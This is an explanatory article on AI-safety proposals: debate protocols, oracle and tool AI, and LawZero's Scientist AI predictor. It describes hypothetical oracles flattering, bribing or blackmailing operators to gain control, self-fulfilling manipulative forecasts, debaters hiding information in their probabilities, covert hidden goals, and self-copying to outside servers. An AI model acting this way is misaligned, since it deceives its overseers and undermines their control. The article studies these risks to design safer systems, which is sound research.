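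Bob can respond to the flawed 1,000-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. Every step then has a probability of 99.9%, but the conclusion has a probability of zero. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the best she can do is pick a step that is probably true and gain the difference between 99.9% and 100%. Bob lost the older game if he couldn't find Alice's mistake, but now he wins if neither player can find a mistake, because Alice has to find one in his answer.

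But a dishonest Bob can give the same answer when all 1,000 steps are true, and an honest Alice then earns about as little. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

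Without stability, Bob can still defeat a false argument, but he can also defeat some true ones. The 2020 problem therefore remains for long chains of argument in which every step must hold, because the protocol still can't distinguish sound arguments from flawed ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it does not certify the result of any single debate. Bob's workload in the proof rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a real debate would have to cover the 1,000 steps a few at a time. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but training would still have to find him. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

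### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer on each. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

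Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her. If the majority is against her, she has miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she calls supportive. Bob can check one of those papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error, without knowing beforehand where the errors are. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, one error would change the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

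A debate of d rounds exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With 99 subclaims per round, five rounds and a ρ of 4, the full argument has about 9.5 billion end points, but roughly 3,000 debates would expose a lie 95% of the time. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each question separately. Both properties improve on the prover-estimator result.

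Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that one can learn about it only by asking it questions. Bob and the judge together then need a number of judgements proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is about 1,000 for the chain of 1,000 independent steps. Getting past this limit would require a further assumption about how human judgement works, and nobody has yet found a convincing one.

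*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. Classical results let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but only when the verifier has a full mathematical description of the problem, which human judgement doesn't provide. The paper gives single-prover protocols for two special cases. In one, the result doesn't change if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so the verifier can spot-check them. In the other, the black box that supplies the answers has a simple algebraic form, which may suit a database better than a person. The 1,000-step chain fails the first condition because one wrong answer changes its result.

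All of these proofs treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for mistakes by a person checking a single model's claim. Its bounds show how to balance the risk of letting a false claim through with too few checks against the risk of rejecting a true one with too many. Over 100 checks, a reviewer who gets 99% of them right could reject a flawless argument up to 63% of the time. Those checks would have only about a one-in-ten chance of hitting a single flaw among 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested the setup only with language models in both roles, so the error rates of human reviewers remain unknown.

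### Correct verdicts and learnable ones

Even a debate that always ends in the right verdict may have unwanted effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements, which has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. Alice can use this tolerance to shift her probabilities slightly and pass on information unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and Alice still wins honestly. Comparing her probabilities across several rounds makes persistent shifting harder, but gives the verifier more work. Holland and colleagues claim only that this limits the strategy they studied. They measured the information in the transcript, not whether it would influence a human judge.

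In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can learn the right answers. Most earlier proofs assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Here the debaters have to work this out from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that in some problems, the number of mistakes is a large multiple of the number of misjudged debates. It is unclear how closely any real training run resembles these constructed examples.

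They also doubt that advanced AI will owe its advantage to solving PSPACE problems. More likely, it will have learned facts about the world that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano had a similar concern in 2020, when they distinguished between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, to which debate is better suited, and knowledge that comes from patterns in data.

### Mathematics older than language models

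None of these proofs depends on language models. The debaters are abstract algorithms, and much of the mathematics is older than the proposal. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors trace the study of arguments between provers with unlimited computing power to 1981, and doubly-efficient debate adapts a model developed for delegating computations to untrusted machines. The measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues use comes from earlier work on how many queries an algorithm must make. Prover-estimator debate draws on a newer idea, from 2021, about predictions that an observer can't distinguish from the truth, but that idea doesn't depend on language models either.

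Language models gave theorists a reason to care about this problem and provided examples, such as contracts and computer code too long for a person to review. But the finding that redirected the theory, which Barnes and Christiano published in 2020, came from debates between people about physics puzzles. Models may matter more for the next question, which is how many of the claims we want checked have stable arguments that a debater can find.

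## What were oracle AI and tool AI, and why were they set aside?

Oracle AI and tool AI, both older proposals than debate, limit what a system does. An oracle AI only answers questions, and a tool AI only displays options. Debate instead relies on an opponent to keep a capable system honest.

Oracle AI and tool AI are easy to confuse because both leave action to people, but they differ in whether the system has goals. An oracle may be an agent, meaning a system that chooses its outputs to bring something about, but its designers allow it only to answer questions. A tool, as its advocates described it, has no goals. That would make it safer than an oracle, and much of the argument in 2012 was about whether anyone could build one.

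### An agent confined to answering

An oracle is appealing because people can consult it before they build anything riskier. In *Re: Passive AI*, an early mailing-list message, Bostrom argued that a wise user could ask questions whose answers make later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but without an oracle, such a person would presumably build a world-changing AI directly.

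Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They started from the premise that human intelligence is probably not an upper limit. A system far above it would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Ensuring that an AI's goals were sound had proved harder than researchers expected, so they thought a more restricted system was worth considering. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

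A clever enough oracle could use its answers to flatter, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control. A forecast can also do damage without scheming by the oracle. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the forecast come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this a self-fulfilling prediction, or a fixed point, and warns that a system judged on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

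Suppose depositors trust an oracle and somebody asks it whether a bank will survive the month. Predicting failure would start a run on the bank, while predicting survival would calm everyone down, so either answer would prove accurate. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the oracle no reason to choose the harmless answer, and would favour the harmful one if a collapse were slightly easier to predict.

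This argument holds only if the answer influences the thing it describes, the oracle can predict that influence, and training rewards accuracy measured after people have read the answer. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, so they don't raise this problem. For questions about markets or politics, where an answer can affect the outcome, a designer has to change the reward or the permitted answers.

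### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which changed how the oracle is rewarded. An automated system rewards accuracy only when a random process hides the answer from everybody, for example once in 100 times. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before they read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, but that answer would earn no reward if people read it.

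The invented companies in their experiment show why this removes the incentive. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. The table gives the results for three forecasts, with squared error as the penalty.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Penalty if people read it | Penalty if it stays hidden |
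|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after publication, does best by announcing 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes it exactly true. The counterfactual oracle is scored only in the last column, where the profit is 6 whatever it forecasts. Announcing 10.5 would lower its average score by about 0.2 per question and gain it nothing in the other 99 cases out of 100.

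The squared error also rewards an honest estimate when the outcome is uncertain. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 has an average penalty of 4, and a forecast of 8 has an average penalty of 8. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If people do read its forecast of 6, the company will earn 7.8. This may be acceptable for a warning, since it is useful to know how many people an epidemic would kill without the oracle's warning. But the oracle can't forecast the toll after the government has read the warning and responded.

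The automated system must also be able to check the answer. The oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody actually tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. When an answer is hidden, the operators must not ask another oracle the same question, because the original oracle would then be rewarded for predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are hidden, which might be one in 100.

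The proof that the oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating its readers assumes that nothing it writes can corrupt the automated check. The proof also covers only the reward, so if training produced an oracle that pursued something else, which Hubinger calls the inner alignment problem, it might still have a reason to manipulate them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers written by its operators. The list could be as short as yes and no, and it leaves out anything that could plausibly lead to the oracle's release. Because people read every answer, they can follow the oracle's advice and base its reward on the results. To find the most promising research project on a list, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did.

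But the low-bandwidth oracle can again gain from a self-fulfilling answer, so it suits only questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose the operators consider five bits safe, which allows 32 possible answers. Two oracles giving five bits each could together send any of 1,024 messages, and the combined message might be dangerous even though each half is harmless.

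### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute expected such an AI to act to maximise a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and wanted to find a safe one. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from this approach above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

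He proposed Google Maps as a better model for AI. It scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no incentive to deceive the user because it doesn't count the user's choice as a success.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as differing in one instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well.

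His case depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution, and on the tool displaying its results honestly. He pointed out that nearly all existing software allows this separation, and suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking one. He thought honesty followed from the design, because a tool has no instruction to maximise anything through what it displays. If both conditions held, a very capable tool would be far safer than an agent and still extremely useful. It could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

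Karnofsky insisted that his proposal was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents in a box or agents whose utility function favored helpful answers, and he thought such a function might be as hard to write as a safe one for an unrestricted agent.

He answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. If it could improve itself, programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. People might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would apply a theory of safe utility functions. He thought the proper response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

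### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied within a few months. He thought tool AI sounded safe mainly because it was described in English. In Karnofsky's sketch of the program, one line works out what the user wants, another predicts the consequences of each action, and a third reports the best action. Each line stands for a problem that nobody had solved. Searching for a plan was another, because no program can try every possible action.

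An AI that only reports its results is less safe than it sounds, because people may be unable to check what it reports. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full justification was a tree of billions of positions. A tool AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no person could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers would then want the program to favor plans that people can understand, so it would be choosing what to display by its effect on the reader.

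Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this can go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, predicting that he will kill himself when he reads this and so get rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring answers by how good the outcome is would favour useful falsehoods, and scoring them by the user's happiness might favour persuading him to take drugs.

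This reply is persuasive about plans that people can't check, and those are the plans for which they would most want a superhuman adviser. It doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky allowed that the tool design might turn out to be the best available. He denied that it was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, or that it would remove the need for difficult safety work.

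A comment in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that a tool predicting the consequences of an action could predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the computer displays it. If the tool scores recommendations by the effects of displaying them, it can favour one because of how reading it affects people, which is the same problem oracles have. Karnofsky's distinction therefore holds only if the programmers can keep those effects out of the calculation.

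### Why tools might become agents

Suppose a tool AI works as intended, and a user asks it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself one of those resources and may be better at reaching the goal than anyone else involved. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge.

The user could still refuse, but people often have good reasons to accept. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described this as ordinary practice. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The resulting programs still sometimes surprised the administrator, even after long experience.

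Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a more general case in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that an AI that acts for itself will be worth more economically, because having a person approve every action is slow and expensive. It should also be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose well which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem should outperform one that only makes predictions from the data it receives. Branwen summed this up as "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems".

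The economic argument has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

The claim about intelligence is more doubtful. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is close to Branwen's idea of a tool. The best reply to him is therefore that people will build agents and find them useful, but large predictive models will probably supply most of the intelligence, and the ability to act will be a smaller addition. Choosing training examples or adjusting one's own settings is also a very limited kind of agency, and a system could do both without being free to act in the world.

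Even if this reply is right, people may still turn tools into agents, which takes little extra work if most of the intelligence is in the predictor. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, someone had reportedly connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that this is not a special objection to research on tools. Anyone who can build a safe agent can probably build an unsafe one by the same methods, so the danger exists whatever one works on. That seems right as advice to a researcher choosing a project. It is less helpful to people who hope that tools will be enough, because they would still have to stop others from building agents.

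### How far interest fell

The evidence that interest fell is patchy, though stronger for tool AI than for oracles. Armstrong's undated slides, *AI safety*, list tool AI among "solutions" (the quotation marks are in the original), with the possible flaw that a tool might turn into a maximiser. After GPT-3 appeared, one participant in these debates remarked that few people still proposed simply not letting AI systems act.

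Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the goals of advanced systems. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a good candidate for such a reason. He dropped this assumption after getting to know the field better, as he explained on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked. He was withdrawing a guess about what other people believed, and did not conclude that tools are unsafe or impossible.

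Work on oracles continued after the 2012 debate, much of which took place on the forum LessWrong. The forum's *Oracle AI* index lists several posts by Armstrong from 2015 and 2019, and he announced the results of a $1,000 oracle contest there in June 2020. The index overstates the amount of work on the subject, because some entries concern "reflective oracles", a mathematical device for reasoning about programs that refer to one another. One relevant entry, by Wei Dai in September 2019, equates the counterfactual oracle with ordinary supervised learning on randomly selected episodes. On this view, the protection comes from training only on cases in which the forecast could not affect the outcome.

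In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) shared Karnofsky's doubt that advanced AI must be a single agent with a utility function. He proposed that a broad collection of AI services could provide general intelligence. This idea builds on tool AI but departs from it, since a service may well act in the world within its own task.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) constructed a counterfactual oracle as an example of a system that is not an agent. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the counterfactual world becomes real on the rare occasions when the oracle's answer is hidden. In Holtman's, the designer specifies that world directly by altering the system's model of reality. In his introductory example, a game with two dice, the altered model gives one die a six on every face. The system calculates its output inside the altered model, even though its designers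 know the real world is different.

Language models then gave researchers a real predictor to think about. LessWrong lists a strategy for "conditioning generative models" from September 2022, and work on conditioning predictive models followed in 2023. Conditioning a model means describing some circumstances and having it predict the text they would produce, such as a research paper written by a careful team. Theoretical work on oracles therefore had no obvious gap of several years before May 2023, when Yoshua Bengio proposed what became Scientist AI, though experiments had barely begun.

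## What does Scientist AI keep from the oracle idea, and what does it change?

Scientist AI is a design for a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no preference about what happens once people read the estimate. Like an oracle, it would only answer questions. But while Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to restrict a system that might already have goals, Yoshua Bengio wants to train one that never acquires any.

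Bengio outlined the idea in an essay in May 2023, and tportal's Croatian news report *Jedan od 'kumova AI-ja' želi obuzdati umjetnu inteligenciju* also dates the start of this research to that year. In February 2025 he and twelve co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which appears on LawZero's *Research* page. They warned against building general-purpose agents and proposed a system in which one part generates theories to explain data and the other uses those theories to answer questions.

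On June 3, 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a Montreal-based nonprofit, to develop the design. He said that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that the group had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out the design in detail and argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous.

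### Rewriting text as a record of who said what

A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, so along with facts it learns how people persuade, bargain and deceive. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, attributes this to treating text as if it described the world directly. Even a false statement is good evidence that a particular person made it at a particular time.

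LawZero wants to rewrite the training data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, rather than stating the claim as fact.

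If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat them. A system trained on the rewritten data would mainly learn about the people who made those claims.

Nobody has published a program that does this rewriting. Bengio and colleagues state only the requirements for it, and their examples leave the boundary between factual statements and claims unclear. They treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet they also say that scientific theories that somebody communicates should count as claims. The boundary matters because the system takes factual statements as given, so an error recorded as fact would do more damage than the same error recorded as somebody's opinion.

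### Estimating what is true

The central component, the predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor gives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

Training pushes the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. This is the probability one gets by starting with a weight for every possible causal model of the world, then adjusting each weight according to how well the model explains the data. The starting weights, called the prior, favour models with short descriptions. In symbols, the target for a statement y in context x is

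P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>),

where P<sub>0</sub> is the prior and D<sub>n</sub> is the set of n training records. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a model of the whole world, so a real predictor could only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the target honest because it depends on nothing except the prior and the evidence. It can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

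Most records are communication acts, so the predictor needs a way to learn about more than what people say. It relies on a second component, the explainer, which proposes hypotheses that might account for a record. When somebody claims X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the hypotheses, and the predictor must estimate its probability. For example, if 50 clinics report that a drug lowers blood pressure, a single fact about the drug could explain all 50 reports, while a model without that fact would have to explain each one separately.

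Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain most of the reports in the data, because a single fact can explain many reports at once. A popular misconception can too, so the data must contain enough measurements to distinguish misconceptions from facts. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as an assumption that experiments should check.

### One query from start to finish

The explainer also helps answer questions. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor assigns this a probability of 55%.

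Suppose the explainer hypothesizes that the starting material is pure enough. The predictor gives this a 60% chance. It estimates that the recipe works 85% of the time if the material is pure enough and 10% of the time if it isn't. The combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.55. The system can repeat this with other hypotheses and average the results.

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the explainer does not have to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates everything the explainer proposes. If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, any hypothesis would lead to the same 55%. A real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, so a bad choice of hypotheses could still distort the answer somewhat.

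Before the user sees the 55%, a guardrail decides whether to release it. The guardrail is the same predictor, used to estimate how likely a harmful event would be if the system released the answer and how likely the same event would be if the system withheld it. The designers decide which events count as harmful.

LawZero puts the risk from releasing the toxin answer at 30%. Suppose the risk would be 1% if the system released nothing. Releasing the answer would then raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, about a 42-fold increase. Bengio and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, here about 3.7. If that figure reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer and the user receives only the word "noprediction".

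The guardrail has to forecast the effects of the system's own answers, so its forecasts can again be self-fulfilling. The counterfactual oracle of 2017 avoided this problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Scientist AI instead predicts what would happen if the system released a particular number, and looks for a number that would still be right after its release. In the example of a company whose profit depends on the oracle's forecast, that number is 10.5.

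Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if released, as with a bank that fails only if the oracle predicts failure. Bengio and colleagues would use ordinary program code to choose among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast. They also say that accurately predicting what would happen if a forecast were released is an open problem.

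### Training that ignores what predictions bring about

As with the older oracles, rewarding forecasts for accuracy after people have acted on them would favour self-fulfilling ones. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then loses on purpose.

The proposed remedy is consequence invariance, the requirement that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. The developers fix the data before training starts and score the predictor only on how well it fits that data. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards the effects of the system's answers. It also rules out saving several versions of the predictor, trying them on the public and keeping the most successful, such as the one customers like best, even if the training code stays the same.

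The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. If people later observe an answer's effects, developers can add those observations to the data for a new training run, as more records for the predictor to explain.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement formally. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way under any relabelling of the possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Such training cannot favour one future over another that was equally likely.

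They illustrate the definition with a value that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. If a predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the value to 5, while making only accurate forecasts, by announcing 75% when the value is below 5 and 25% when it is above.

Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor's forecasts must be mirror images. If it forecasts 25% at position 3, it must forecast 75% at position −3. A predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 75% at both positions, so it fails the test. But one that steers towards zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist.

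They require this symmetry of the training process because a half-trained predictor will inevitably make lopsided errors. They concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They leave for later work the question of how the formal definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### What the theorem bounds

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if letting the system answer questions behind its guardrail, rather than withhold every answer, raises the log-odds of a harmful event by more than a chosen limit. The designers name the event in advance, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The ideal posterior supplies the event's probability in both cases, so the definition covers harm that one could foresee from the data.

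Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor serving as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages in each user's conversation, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

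This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caution is necessary because one mistaken belief can cause many errors. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the relevant figure would then be the share of predictors with that belief.

The theorem compares predictors of similar accuracy. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal posterior, and it uses two numbers:

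- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's weights are random.
- C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R at every step of training. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

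The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C × R is small is hard, and nobody can calculate either number directly. The argument about coordinated errors supports a small R, but Bengio and colleagues have not shown that R is small in any specific scenario. They argue that C is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training selects for the dangerous predictors, so training should produce them only by accident.

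That is a reasonable argument, but such accidents could be common. Networks that predict well might tend to develop some form of internal planning, and networks that plan might be dangerous more often than those that don't. C could then be large even though training never rewarded harm. If R were 10<sup>−20,000</sup> and C were 10<sup>20,000</sup>, the theorem would be true but useless. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

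Two further assumptions are that the prior and the data were not chosen to make the predictions cause harm, and that the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect predictor. Checking each answer separately does not ensure that the guardrail is adequate, because a thousand answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

A simpler result doesn't depend on the assumption about training. Given unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior. This doesn't rule out dangerous predictors along the way, which is the problem the main theorem addresses.

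### Exclusions and missing experiments

The theorem addresses the danger that a predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude hostile queries and deployments in which several predictors interact.

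They leave open whether the data contain enough information for the ideal posterior to identify a hazard. This may be the most important omission for a guardrail, because if the data contain no evidence of how an action could kill people, an honest predictor will report a low risk and the guardrail will let the action through.

No published experiment appears to have tested the predictor. The empirical paper on LawZero's research page examines whether existing language models notice when somebody disturbs their internal activations. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources that would be essential to "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". Scientist AI therefore has less experimental support than the 2017 counterfactual oracle, which had a small demonstration with invented companies.

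Some useful tests would not need a full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a predictor pairs of otherwise identical queries, one asking whether X is true and the other whether somebody claimed X. Other tests would check whether its answers stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a statement. The full design starts from random weights, but researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data and see whether it gives more accurate and less flattering answers.

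According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A convincing demonstration would cost far more than the roughly $35 million LawZero had raised by April 2026, because a system that could match the leading models would take billions.

### From an oracle without goals to an agent

The older oracle designs were meant to contain a finished system. Bengio and colleagues instead want to "train the AI within the box", which should make it very unlikely to acquire preferences. In this respect Scientist AI is closer to Karnofsky's tool AI, which was also supposed to have no goals. Karnofsky inferred the absence of goals from the program's instructions, but nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, so Bengio has to achieve it through training.

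The lack of agency was also the main selling point in 2025. In April 2026 Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, asked Bengio whether the lack of agency was really central to the idea. Bengio replied that his communication of this "could have been better". He said he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals that could serve as safe oracles, while other people were asking for and building agents.

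In the short term, he proposes using the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, since stopping a harmful action requires only a forecast of its effects. After that, LawZero intends to build an agent from the predictor. A program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then carry out an action that scores well.

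This is almost the same step that separated a tool from an agent in Karnofsky's account. The February 2025 paper described a similar procedure as dangerous because a malicious user could repeatedly ask the system what to do next and feed back the results. The planned agent would include safety conditions that such a user would leave out.

Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused for an agent, but the July 2026 theorem does not cover agents, and extending it may be difficult. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. They can use an imperfect definition because training never pushes the predictor to get around it. An agent that searches through thousands of actions for one that passes the safety check would put optimisation pressure on the definition,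 and on any errors the predictor makes in applying it.

### Three objections

A system without goals can still give harmful advice. For example, the best plan for curing cancer might involve building a powerful agent. This is the old argument that AI tools tend to become agents, and it still applies when the predictor has no preferences.

LawZero relies on the guardrail and on limits to access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could accept only factual queries and refuse questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. These limits would stop some dangerous requests but also block many valuable ones, since people often want an adviser to forecast how others will behave. A plan whose dangers the predictor can't predict would still get through.

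Another objection is that agents do better science. Observing that two things occur together doesn't show which causes which, and the usual way to find out is to change one of them. An agent can choose its own experiments, but Scientist AI would have to learn from data others collected. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this limit. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system would average their predictions and not seek an experiment to decide between them.

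A passive system can learn something about causes, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. The training data would include medical trials and other past experiments, and the causal models would respect the order of events in time. People could also ask the predictor which new experiment would be most informative and run it themselves. That would probably be slower than letting an agent run the whole process, which is a disadvantage in a competitive field.

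Bengio thinks that training on what is true might make the system more capable than today's models. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would then have good reason to invest in the method. Bengio replied that the companies were focused on short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics is now available, but it covers safety and the case of unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show which approach works better with a fixed amount of computing power.

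The most serious objection is that goals could arise even though training never rewards them. A network might develop an internal process that pursues its own goal while giving accurate answers nearly all the time. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to make many coordinated errors on safety questions, and that training must include enough of those questions to penalise the errors. They also expect the explainer to expose hidden reasoning, because its hypotheses are in ordinary language and must support the predictor's conclusions.

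This reply covers only knowledge the network can express in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its internal activations could contain knowledge that never appears in an explanation, and that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that the safety bound doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden process could do harm only through errors that the bound already counts. That is correct if C and R are small, but nobody has measured either.

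## How did eliciting latent knowledge turn into probing work?

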